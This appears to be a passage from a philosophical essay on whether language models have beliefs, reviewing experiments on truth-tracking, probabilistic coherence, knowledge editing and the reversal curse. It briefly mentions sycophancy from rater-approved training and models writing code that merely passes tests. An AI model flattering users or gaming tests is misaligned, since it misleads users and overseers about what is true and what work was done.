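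Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that gives this reply some support. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from nothing but lists of moves. They then trained probes on the model's activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and the probes erred only 1.7 per cent of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers left every game that began with one of them out of the training data, the model played equally well in those games. Training on prediction alone had produced states that tracked the position on the board, which no token in the list describes. Later work complicates the picture. Lin and colleagues suggested that the model chooses its moves by thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles, though even a clumsy use of the board state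 requires the model to represent it.

### How far the reply from usefulness goes

Levinstein and Herrmann do not claim that tracking truth is always useful. They cite theoretical work by Smead on when natural selection favours creatures that misperceive what they stand to gain, and models by several philosophers in which a creature does best by not learning from its surroundings at all. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

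A critic can add that Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves in games that followed the rules, so its training data contained no systematic errors, whereas ordinary text contains many. Sydney discovers her mistake when she reaches into an empty fridge. But when a model in pre-training assigns a low probability to a popular falsehood that appears in the text, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the falsehood more probable. Training a model to predict text therefore favours truth only where writers are mostly right, or where the model can tell which ones are wrong.

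Goldstein and Levinstein report that the philosopher Karen Neander argues that certain perceptual states in toads represent small, dark, moving objects. Toads with these states caught more flies and left more descendants. Most small, dark, moving objects in a pond are flies, so a toad does well even though its state does not distinguish flies from other such objects. Similarly, what careful writers assert is mostly true. A model might have states that track only what careful writers assert, and for most of its training text those states would be as useful for prediction as states that track truth.

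Levinstein and Herrmann face the same difficulty when they train probes to detect truth. They list properties that a probe might detect instead, such as being true and easy to check online, being true and commonly believed, or being believed by most Westerners. On uncontroversial sentences, all of these would look much like truth, so a training process that encounters mostly such sentences would also do little to distinguish them from it.

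Velleman considered whether belief might aim at something other than truth, such as fitting how things appear or leading to successful action. He rejected these alternatives because a false belief would then be faultless whenever it fitted the appearances or proved useful, whereas people call a false belief wrong in any case. A state that tracked only what careful writers assert would have the same defect, which counts against calling it a belief. If all those writers made the same error, nothing in how the state works would push it towards correction.

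People are often in a similar position. Sydney believes that Paris is in France mainly because books and teachers told her so, and if they had all been wrong, she would be wrong too. But she could take a train there and check, which a model with only its training text cannot do. A model that can search the web or process a photograph has other ways to check. Good prediction may also take more than a record of opinion. A model that can continue both a flat-earth pamphlet and a satellite engineer's manual has to produce different claims about the same planet. One efficient way to do this is to represent the shape of the Earth once and the pamphleteers' errors separately. A model built this way would have a state that tracks truth even while it wrote the pamphlet. Only experiments can show whether models are built this way.

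### Answers that a program can check

Premise 2 mentions approval as well as prediction. Raters can reward only what seems right to them, so training on their ratings favours truth as far as they can recognise it. Beyond that point, it may favour answers that sound right or, as with sycophancy, agree with the user.

Premise 2 is false when a model is trained on answers that a program can check, because the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. Suppose the task is to find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The program compares the model's answer with 5,050, and the training algorithm reinforces the working that led to the answer only if the two match, no matter how well written the answer is.

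How far automatically checked rewards direct a model's training toward truth depends on the subject. Arithmetic and computer code are the clearest cases. Dates, capitals and chemical symbols are an intermediate case, because a program can compare answers with a reference list, but the training then favours whatever the list contains, including its errors. Other subjects have no such list. Levinstein and Herrmann give examples of sentences that nobody could label as true or false without dispute, among them that Barry Bonds is the best baseball player of all time, that France is hexagonal, and that Caesar invaded Gaul out of ambition. They wanted to show how few sentences are suitable for training a probe, but a program that gives out rewards could not use these sentences either. On these subjects a model's training still consists of prediction and approval.

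Even in mathematics, the check usually covers only the final answer and not the steps. Claude's reply about manganese would have earned the full reward despite giving the wrong atomic number for iron. Incorrect code can also pass its tests if they cover too few cases. A model that has learned to write code to pass the tests has states that track the tests, much as a toad's states track small dark objects.

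It is also uncertain whether learning to get sums right makes a model more accurate about history. The model may learn a general procedure that helps with any subject, such as checking each step against what it has already worked out, or it may learn methods that work only on equations. The argument from training is therefore much weakened for mathematics and code, but less so for subjects where people disagree. This would be an odd place to draw the line between having beliefs and having none, unless a model can have beliefs about some subjects and not others. Herrmann and Levinstein leave room for this by granting that a model might track truth piecemeal.

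Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that write a program, run its tests and revise their plan when a test fails. The error message enters the context window and changes the model's activations, so its later output depends on what happened when the program ran. This regulation happens in the present, without any change to the weights, and Rosen's fifteen-year-old world suggests that present regulation is the kind that matters.

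### Tests where truth and popular opinion differ

To find out whether a state tracks truth or likely text, a researcher needs cases where the two differ. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions fall into 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. One question is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" The popular answer is that you will get arthritis, but in fact nothing much happens.

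The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller models of the same design. A critic would expect this, because a better predictor of text should also be better at reproducing popular errors. Answers of "I have no comment" counted as truthful, so a model could score perfectly without asserting anything. The researchers separately measured how informative the answers were.

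OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 states that the base model, trained just to predict text, did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but did much better after further training on human feedback. That training probably taught the model few new facts about knuckle cracking. More likely, the base model had already stored both the myth and the correction, and the later training made it give the correction more often. If so, the low scores of 2021 partly measured which kind of writer the models were imitating.

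The benchmark has since become harder to interpret. In January 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could pick the right option in a multiple-choice version nearly 80 per cent of the time without using the question, often because the wrong options resembled one another and the right one stood out. Evans and two colleagues then published a version with one right and one wrong option for each question. The models they tested scored about the same on both versions, so they had probably not relied on such rules.

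TruthfulQA's age is a more serious problem. Its questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so a model trained in 2025 or 2026 may have processed them many times. An article about knuckle cracking and arthritis is also now at least as likely to debunk the connection as to assert it, so a model can answer correctly by producing likely text. A high score from a 2026 model is therefore weak evidence that it tracks truth rather than likely text, which is the difference TruthfulQA was meant to measure. SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, does not solve this problem. It contains over 4,000 short questions with a single agreed answer, but many concern obscure facts about which there is no popular misconception, so a wrong answer is more likely to reflect missing information than a copied error.

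A model's score on a benchmark of fixed questions does not settle whether anything regulates its states for truth, because regulation depends on how a state responds when the facts change, and the benchmark does not change them. A model with a state that tracks truth may still score low because it continues the text as a misinformed writer would, and a model may score high only because it has learned what fact-checkers write.

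A better test would use facts that have changed. In 2019 Burundi moved its political capital from Bujumbura to Gitega, so most existing text that named the capital became out of date. A model that reproduced the most frequent statement would still answer "Bujumbura". A model that answers "Gitega", but gives Bujumbura when asked about 2010, has at least given more weight to recent and authoritative text. That is closer to tracking the truth, though the model could still be tracking careful opinion.

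Levinstein and Herrmann also suggest varying how much the situation rewards accuracy. A researcher could ask a model to think hard about whether a sentence is true and check whether its activations represent truth more clearly. The same approach works with the model's answers alone. If a model repeats a myth in casual conversation but corrects it when a user asks it to be careful, it had stored more than the myth. If it repeats the myth either way, it may have stored nothing more accurate.

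The most direct test avoids stored facts. Suppose a researcher gives a model a series of messages in which five flatmates each mention that there is beer in the fridge, followed by a note that Bryan took the last bottle an hour after the final message. She then asks what the flatmates would say is in the fridge, and what is actually in it. Nearly every sentence about the beer supports answering "beer" to both questions, but that answer is correct only for the first. This is a false-belief task with a question about reality added, and it needs the same care as the popcorn example, such as stating that nobody has bought more beer since. A model that answers both questions correctly across many new stories is distinguishing what people think from what is true, at least within the situation described to it. Shanahan's claim that a model's mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth would then be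 hard to maintain for that model, although its sensitivity might not extend to what it learned in training.

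## Logical and probabilistic coherence

No two truths contradict each other, so a model whose states all tracked the truth would never contradict itself. Researchers can test for coherence on almost any subject, even when they do not know the truth. If a model names Gitega as Burundi's current political capital and then names Bujumbura, at least one answer is wrong. It is harder to say how coherent a model must be to count as having beliefs.

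### The rules

Beliefs are logically consistent if they could all be true together. Sydney's beliefs are inconsistent if she believes both that there is beer in the fridge and that the fridge is empty. Beliefs are closed under implication if they include everything that follows from them. A weaker standard is closure under obvious implication. If Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge and that the fridge is in the kitchen, she should also believe that there is beer in the kitchen.

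*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) calls a set of credences coherent if a single probability distribution assigns exactly those numbers to the claims. The table gives four consequences of this definition. In the examples, A is "it will be warm tomorrow", with a credence of 0.8, and B is "it will rain tomorrow", with a credence of 0.7.

| Rule | Formula | Example |
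|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(not A) = 1 − P(A) | "It will not be warm" must have 0.2 |
| Conjunction | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | "Warm and rainy" must have between 0.5 and 0.7 |
| Disjunction | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | If "warm and rainy" has 0.6, "warm or rainy" must have 0.9 |
| Implication | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | "It will rain heavily" can have at most 0.7 |

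A model whose credences break the rules of probability can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book. Suppose a model gives 0.70 to "there is beer in the fridge" and 0.40 to "there is no beer in the fridge", and will buy or sell a bet that pays one dollar if a claim is true at a price equal to its credence in that claim. It buys both bets for $1.10. Exactly one of the claims is true, so it gets back $1.00 and loses ten cents, whatever is in the fridge. If the two credences added up to 0.90, a bookmaker could buy both bets from the model for 90 cents, and the model would again lose ten cents.

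A language model has no money, and a person with incoherent credences could refuse to bet. In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument for coherence that doesn't involve betting. The Brier score penalizes each credence by its squared distance from the truth (1 or 0). If the model has credence 0.7 that there is beer and 0.4 that there is none, it scores 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 if there is beer and 0.7² + 0.6² = 0.85 if there is none. Credences of 0.65 and 0.35, which obey the negation rule, score 0.245 and 0.845, so they are closer to the truth in both cases. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth however the facts turn out. Hess and Levine cite a later result that extends this to every scoring rule that rewards honest reports.

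The proof gives a system a reason to be coherent only if the system aims at accuracy, and it is disputed whether language models do.

### Whether the rules bind a language model

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) starts by distinguishing the irrational, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, from the arational, such as a toaster, to which the rules of rationality do not apply. A language model that gives contradictory answers could be irrational or arational.

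Hofweber and colleagues argue that people should avoid contradictions because they learn from the world, which contains none. Evidence may conflict, but it is evidence about something coherent. A model in pre-training learns from text, which contradicts itself. If half the writers on a subject assert a claim and the other half deny it, a model that reproduces both sides is doing what it was trained to do, and requiring it to be coherent would interfere with that. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that coherence norms do not in general bind models that have only had pre-training.

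Their conclusion changes for models that developers train further for truthfulness, because producing truths then becomes part of the function of the models' internal states. Two contradictory states cannot both be true, so at least one of them fails at its function, and Joyce's argument applies to the model's credences as it does to a person's. The authors think the same could hold for a model that receives input from a camera, or for one whose developers chose the training text because it was true. Text that merely happened to be true would not give the states that function.

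They concede that human raters reward what the raters believe is true, which may not be closely enough connected to what is true. Another problem is that their argument depends on what the developers were trying to achieve. The case of the world that came into existence fifteen years ago suggested that a state's present behaviour matters more than its history. If so, a base model that used a single representation of the Earth's shape to continue very different texts might benefit from coherence, whatever its developers intended.

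Coherence can also be evidence of belief even if no norm requires it. Herrmann and Levinstein require coherence on the grounds that an incoherent model has no identifiable picture of the world, and this reason applies to a base model as much as to a chatbot.

Hofweber and colleagues also need a way to assign credences to a model, since a model's probabilities belong to tokens and not to claims. To meet Keeling and Street's objection that the probability of "yes" leaves out "yep", they add up the probabilities of every reply that expresses assent to the question "Is it the case that *p*?", do the same for dissent, and ignore everything else:

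credence in *p* = probability of assent ÷ (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.56 to replies like "yes" and "yeah", 0.14 to replies like "no", and 0.30 to replies that avoid the question. Its credence in *p* is 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.14) = 0.8. The definition does not guarantee a credence of 0.2 in the negation, which a researcher has to measure with a separate question. This is deliberate, because if the definition made every model coherent, there would be nothing to test. According to the paper, the method works only for revealed belief and fails for a model that lies. It also uses the probabilities at the moment of answering, which might differ if the model first wrote out a chain of thought.

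Even with a measure of credence, a contradiction is hard to interpret. A model pre-trained on contradictory text and then trained for truthfulness may contradict itself because it is irrational or because it learned its text faithfully. Hofweber and colleagues therefore propose training models from scratch on text in which researchers control the amount of contradiction. In a companion study, the model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the training text was, which they consider mostly encouraging for the idea that rational norms have an effect. But the probabilities of a system that only predicted text would also track this, so the result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

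### Testing implications

Early language models often failed simple consistency checks. *BeliefBank* (2021) proposed that a system with a belief should answer paraphrases of a question alike ("Is an eagle a bird?", "Is an eagle a type of bird?") and get the belief's implications right, such as that eagles lay eggs. The researchers then gave a language model a memory that stored its earlier answers and supplied the relevant ones as context for new questions, which made the system more consistent and more accurate.

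In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral for closure under obvious implication. They used the Leap-of-Thought dataset, in which each item has two premises and a conclusion, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". When a model accepted both premises, the item counted as coherent if the model also accepted the conclusion and incoherent if it rejected the conclusion. Items on which the model rejected a premise did not count.

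Claude-instant-1.2 was both the most accurate and the most coherent model. Size was only loosely related to coherence, and instruction tuning made no difference to a Mistral model with seven billion parameters. One limitation the paper acknowledges is that questions with fixed answers give a narrow view of belief. Another is that a model that answered "yes" to everything would get a perfect coherence score. A model could also accept that blackbirds have wings because it had memorised the sentence, without inferring it. Using questions about invented animals, some with false conclusions, would deal with both of these scoring problems.

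### Testing probabilities

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of future events. Twelve pairs concerned the weather in England and twelve concerned politics, such as whether Greece would leave the EU by 2025. The models had to reply with a bare number for each event, and for combinations of the two events using "and", "or" and "not". Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

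P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

In all four models, some of these sums deviated systematically from zero. The deviations were larger when a sum had more plus signs than minus signs, a pattern psychologists had already found in people. They were smaller, but still present, in the larger model of each family.

The pattern matters because it could arise even if the model's underlying credences are coherent. This would happen if the model pulled every answer some way towards 0.5, as if it were combining a small sample of evidence with a cautious starting assumption. For example, underlying values of 0.30 for A, 0.20 for "B and not A", and 0.50 for "A or B" are coherent, because the first two add up to the third. If the model gives four fifths of each value plus 0.1, its answers are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two now exceed the third by 0.10, because the added 0.1 is counted twice on one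 side and once on the other. Zhu and Griffiths favour an account of this kind for models as well as people, but their data cannot confirm it, since a rival account based on random noise predicts much the same pattern.

Models have since improved a great deal, but unevenly. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) still concluded that the models of the time could not represent probabilities coherently. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou) criticises calibration, the usual test of confidence. A model passes if, for example, about 70 per cent of the claims to which it gives a confidence of 0.7 are true, but its estimates can still be incoherent. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, from the same project, reports that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier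 of two questions 31 per cent of the time. Common methods of improving calibration left such violations unchanged.

The most detailed recent test is by Potash (2026), who in *Latent Coherence* examined seven models, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. He tested the law of total probability, which follows from the rules above. In one item, three news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and their track records give a clue to which is which. A model answers five questions in separate conversations, so that it cannot adjust one answer to match another. The correct answers are these:

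- The plant will close: 0.307.
- One of the sources, the *Gazette*, is careful: 0.258.
- The *Gazette* is careless: 0.742.
- The plant will close, supposing that the *Gazette* is careful: 0.114.
- The plant will close, supposing that it is careless: 0.374.

To be coherent, the direct answer must equal the weighted average over the two possibilities, 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash measured the gap, in log-odds, between each model's direct answer and the average implied by its other answers. Log-odds are the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and near a probability of 0.5 a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that change with the wording from gaps that persist.

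| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Tokens of reasoning per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The two columns of gaps come from different sets of questions and use different kinds of average, so the gaps are comparable only within a column. The average gap is less than two percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but Gemini's persists when the wording changes, while GLM's mostly scatters around zero, so averaging several answers would remove much of it. All seven models did almost perfectly on the simplest check, which is whether the probabilities they give to a complete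 list of possibilities add up to 1.

When the records stated every number, the models treated the synthetic items as arithmetic and left almost no gap, so coherence on those items shows that they can calculate. The items that described the sources only in words, such as "usually", are more informative because the models had to form their own probabilities. On the hardest of these, where the claim combined several smaller claims, Gemini's gap rose to 0.64 and Haiku's to 0.80.

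Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Potash points out that part of this connection is automatic, because if two estimates of the same quantity disagree, at least one is wrong. For example, DeepSeek was asked what share of batteries would have kept their capacity if technicians had charged them all slowly. It answered 0.67, which was the share among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, most of which came from a better production line. Its answers to the component questions implied the correct value, 0.605.

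Potash compared three wordings of a question and found that the models' credences were no more coherent under the wording that drew out more reasoning. The study is limited because its estimates of persistence rest on 83 cases and the models ran at different reasoning settings. It also tests credences formed from a page of records, so it provides little evidence about what a model stored in training.

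### Staying consistent as the text grows

A model can be coherent about separate questions and still fail to maintain its position during a long text. Testing this is difficult because a model's skill at a task affects how consistent it looks. A model that answers a mathematics problem correctly twice looks consistent because it can do the mathematics, while a mistake in the second answer looks like a change of mind.

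*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. It checks whether a model holds the same belief before and after the text is extended. Greater size alone did not make models more consistent, but further pre-training on code and mathematics did. Those models also made more logical errors, which suggests that a model can keep to its position and still reason badly from it.

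An older study with a similar idea reached a more hopeful result about model size. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) gave OpenAI models number sequences with more than one legitimate continuation, such as 1, 2, 4, which can continue with 8 (doubling) or 7 (adding 1, then 2, then 3). More capable models chose more consistently across contexts, although they still gave substantial probability to the other correct answers. The tasks and models differ, so the two results do not directly conflict. A change from 8 to 7 is also probably not a contradiction, since both are right, but it would be a contradiction for the model to choose doubling and then write a justification that assumes addition.

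In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) study the case in which the model never writes its position down. The model makes a secret choice in a guessing game, and they test whether its answers stay faithful to that choice over many turns. They argue that current models often lack a stable internal representation to base such answers on. Suppose a model is asked to choose an animal secretly, then says that the animal is a mammal, lives in water and is larger than a car. All three answers fit a whale, but the model could have made each one agree with the earlier ones without having any animal in mind. A transcript free of contradictions therefore can't show whether the model had chosen an animal.

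### Coherence without belief

Fiction raises the same problem on a larger scale. A detective novel can be free of contradictions even though its author believes hardly any of it. A model that consistently continued a story in which Paris is in Belgium could follow every rule in the table when describing the story's events without believing that they happened.

Coherent credences can be wrong. Zhu and Griffiths give the example of someone who assigns 0.6 to heads and 0.4 to tails for a fair coin. These credences sum to 1, as the negation rule requires, and nobody could make a Dutch book against the person who holds them, but the true probability of each side is 0.5.

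Coherence is even less informative about a state found inside a model. The claims that there is beer in the fridge and that Bryan is at home allow four scenarios, depending on which of them are true. Suppose each scenario has a weight from 0 to 1, the four weights add up to 1, and the value of a claim is the total weight of the scenarios in which it is true. These values obey every rule of probability, whatever the weights mean. If the weights reflect how likely Sydney thinks each scenario is, the values are her credences. But the weights could also reflect how much she would like each scenario, how likely her flatmate thinks it is, or how often it occurs in novels.

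Hess and Levine suggest looking for a model's beliefs by searching for functions of its activations that obey the laws of probability. If several such functions nearly agree on one probability distribution, they write, we might say that the model has beliefs. The four scenarios show that such a search could find a coherent measure of something other than belief. Testing more rules can rule out some of these measures. A state that tracked falsity would pass the negation test, since its values for a claim and its negation would still add up to 1. It would usually fail the conjunction test, because "A and B" is at least as likely to be false as A alone. But no number of such tests would distinguish Sydney's credences from her flatmate's. Researchers who train probes to find coherent directions in the activations face the same problem.

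### Why perfect coherence is too much to ask

Someone who believes the axioms of arithmetic does not believe every theorem that follows from them, since some of those theorems are still unproved. If belief required complete closure under implication, nobody would believe the axioms. Closure would also require anyone with two contradictory beliefs to believe every claim, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.

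Full consistency is difficult even to check. Hofweber and colleagues note that deciding whether a set of logical statements can all be true is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Thirty unrelated claims allow more than a billion combinations of true and false, and 300 allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Neither a brain nor a computer could rule out every conflict in a set that large by going through the combinations.

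Inconsistent beliefs can be reasonable even when the credences behind them are coherent. In 1965 the philosopher D. C. Makinson described an author who believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that it must contain mistakes. If the book makes 200 independent claims and she gives each a credence of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. These coherent credences support both her confidence in each statement and her doubt about the whole, although the statements and the doubt cannot all be true.

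Almost no model probabilities pass a test that requires exact coherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checked whether models' individual probabilities were consistent with their conditional ones. At most 0.21 per cent of the measured pairs satisfied all the constraints exactly, but the typical pair was close to coherent. Across models, the median adjustment needed was 1.5 percentage points for the locations of cities, 5.2 for the uses of medicines and 6.2 for the definitions of words. People also break the rules of probability and would do badly on the exact test too.

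Measuring how far a model is from coherence is better than classifying it as coherent or incoherent, but nobody has established how large a distance rules out belief. The kind of incoherence also matters. If a model's answers scatter around one value when the wording changes, it makes sense to treat that value as the model's credence and the scatter as noise. But if the model keeps answering 0.60 when asked directly while its other answers keep implying 0.45, there is no single credence to attribute to it, and a person who relies on it will get a different number depending on how she asks.

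## Integration with related facts

A set of sentences can be coherent even if changing one has no effect on the others. For example, three cards in a box might read "The beer is in the fridge", "The fridge is in the kitchen" and "The beer is in the kitchen". The cards are consistent, and the third follows from the first two. But if someone replaces the first card with "The beer is in the garage", the third stays the same, so the two contradict each other.

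If Sydney thinks the beer is in the kitchen and then accepts that it is in the garage, she will stop expecting to find it in the kitchen. Her beliefs about the beer are integrated, which means that accepting one claim changes what she says about related ones. Researchers test a language model for integration by changing one fact or adding a new one, then asking about related ones.

### Beliefs and subdoxastic states

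Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, used integration to separate beliefs from other states that store information. People can tell whether a sentence in their language is grammatical, but they usually can't say how. Their minds may store rules of grammar that let them do this, but it would be odd to say that an ordinary speaker believes those rules. Stich used the term "subdoxastic" for such states, which help produce beliefs but are not beliefs.

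He compares the speaker with a linguist. Suppose both believe that if a certain rule belongs to their language, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The linguist also believes that the rule belongs to their language, and so will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. The speaker's mind stores and uses the same rule, but the speaker doesn't draw that conclusion.

Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can help produce almost any other, given the right further beliefs. But a stored rule of grammar affects only a narrow range of beliefs, mostly about what someone has said and whether it was grammatical. Stich requires only that people be able to draw a great many inferences from their beliefs, not that they draw every possible conclusion.

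His other mark of belief is that people can normally report what they believe. A reply to him, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, considers someone who can report a belief but doesn't connect it with her other beliefs. When she thinks about the rule, she judges that it holds. She also believes that if it holds, Chomsky is mistaken, but she has no tendency to draw that conclusion. A language model that stated a fact on request but never applied it would be much like her.

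The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a related requirement, the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that Sydney is thirsty and that Bryan is asleep must also be able to think that Bryan is thirsty and that Sydney is asleep. Language models recombine words so easily that producing such sentences is little evidence that they meet this requirement. Stich's condition is more demanding, because the recombined sentence must also affect what the model concludes.

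### Editing one fact

Knowledge-editing methods alter some of a model's weights to correct a single fact without retraining the model. One of them, ROME, targets layers that seem to work as a memory, in which the name of a subject retrieves facts about it.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests whether editing one fact also changes related facts. In one example from its benchmark, RippleEdits, the edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and the model is then asked six kinds of question.

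| What the question checks | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| A logical consequence | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| The edit combined with a fact about Nicholas | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | The answer now includes Nicholas's profession |
| The edit combined with another fact about Prince | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The answer now includes Nicholas |
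| Another name for Prince | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | The answer now includes Nicholas |
| Facts that should survive | Which sibling does Prince have besides Nicholas? | Tyka Nelson |
| Unrelated facts about Prince | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

The researchers counted only edits that worked, and only questions about facts that the model could already state. Across several models of the time, the editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 per cent. These averages overstate integration, because a model can score on the last two rows by leaving facts alone. GPT-2 scored between 14 and 39 per cent, depending on the method, on questions that combined the edit with another fact.

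The researchers also left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". For LLaMA, a model with seven billion parameters, this scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME. The model could therefore combine the new fact with stored ones, but changing the weights had not made the fact available for that. It is less clear whether the higher score is evidence of belief. A model that processes "Imagine that Prince had another sibling" need not believe it, and on Van Leeuwen's account stored beliefs should fill in the background of an imagining. The result is better evidence that the model integrated stored facts, such as what Nicholas did for a living, than that it integrated the new one.

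These models are old, but later papers report the same problem. *RIPPLECOT* (2024), which adds written reasoning to the prompt, notes that edited models do worse as the number of intermediate steps rises. *ChainEdit* (2025) still calls logical consequences the most challenging category.

### Which other facts should change

Scoring integration requires deciding what follows from an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody can do this. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the edit does not determine how likely the model should now be to call Obama American. It is also unclear whether, if the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. An edit also lacks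 the source and conversational context that people use to decide how seriously to take a claim.

RippleEdits has this difficulty too. Prince's new sibling could be his mother's child, or his father's child with someone else. Cohen and colleagues illustrate ripple effects with Lionel Messi's move to a new team, which might change his country of residence. But a footballer can live across the border from his club.

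Uncertainty of this kind can make scores too low. Cohen and colleagues classified 200 failures for each pairing of model and method. LLaMA declined to answer, with words such as "unknown", in 45 per cent of its failures after editing with ROME and in 71 per cent when the new fact was given in the prompt instead. The benchmark counts these replies as wrong, but "unknown" may be the best answer when an edit leaves several possibilities open.

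The argument does not apply to every failure. If Nicholas is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Nicholas's sibling, whatever else one assumes. After ROME edited facts about popular subjects in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, GPT-J answered only 5.5 per cent of the questions about logical consequences correctly. But some of those questions rely on looser rules, such as that siblings have the same mother, so the figure does not show how often the model missed a consequence that was certain.

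Hase and colleagues used an artificial set of facts so that the correct answers would be undisputed. They trained a small language model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences about people and places in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where someone studied affects what job she probably has. A separate statistical model used the same evidence to calculate the probability that an ideal reasoner would give to each claim after an edit. In one case they changed the university that Grace Stone Coates had attended, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model gave the new university but did not infer the new occupation. Across all cases where an edit should have changed an answer of this kind, the model was right 1 per cent of the time.

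This model was tiny, and it broke the rules for "and", "or" and "not" even before it was edited, so a larger one might do better. Hase and colleagues add that such a failure has at least three possible causes: a poor editing method, a model that cannot keep its beliefs consistent, or a model that reproduces the views of many authors and has none of its own. The editing method is a plausible cause, because training doesn't teach a model to treat a few adjustments that make one sentence more probable as new information to reason from. Rewiring Sydney's neurons until she says "garage" would be a poor test of whether she can draw conclusions from what she hears. Further training on generated documents, as in the experiment with baking temperatures, is more like learning by reading, and its effects often extend to related tasks.

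### Reversing a fact

The reversal test avoids much of the dispute about consequences, because if Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is certainly Uriah Hawthorne. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented Hawthorne and other celebrities so that they could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. They then fine-tuned models on short statements about these people, with 30 paraphrases of each. Every paraphrase of a given statement used the same order, either description first or name first.

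When GPT-3 had learned statements with the description first, it supplied the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but scored 0.1 per cent on questions in the opposite order. When it had learned statements with the name first, it scored 50 per cent on questions in the same order and 0.0 per cent in the opposite order. For the facts learned with the name first, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training set. Larger models, more paraphrases and extra examples of facts in both orders did not help.

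The failure occurred only with stored facts. When "A is B" was in the prompt, models could easily answer questions about B. In Stich's terms, the model could make the inference, but the stored fact was not available as a premise when the question started from B.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern for real people. From a list of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 could name a parent for 79 per cent. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity in only 33 per cent of cases, although one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Cruise when asked for her son. This comparison is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences GPT-4 was trained on, and its training may have discouraged it from discussing private individuals.

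More training text does not solve the problem, even though common facts appear in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that word use follows Zipf's law, under which a few items are very frequent and most are rare, so even trillions of tokens contain many facts in one order only. They trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. A good score from a model trained this way would be weak evidence that it had worked out the reverse for itself, because it would have seen each fact in both orders.

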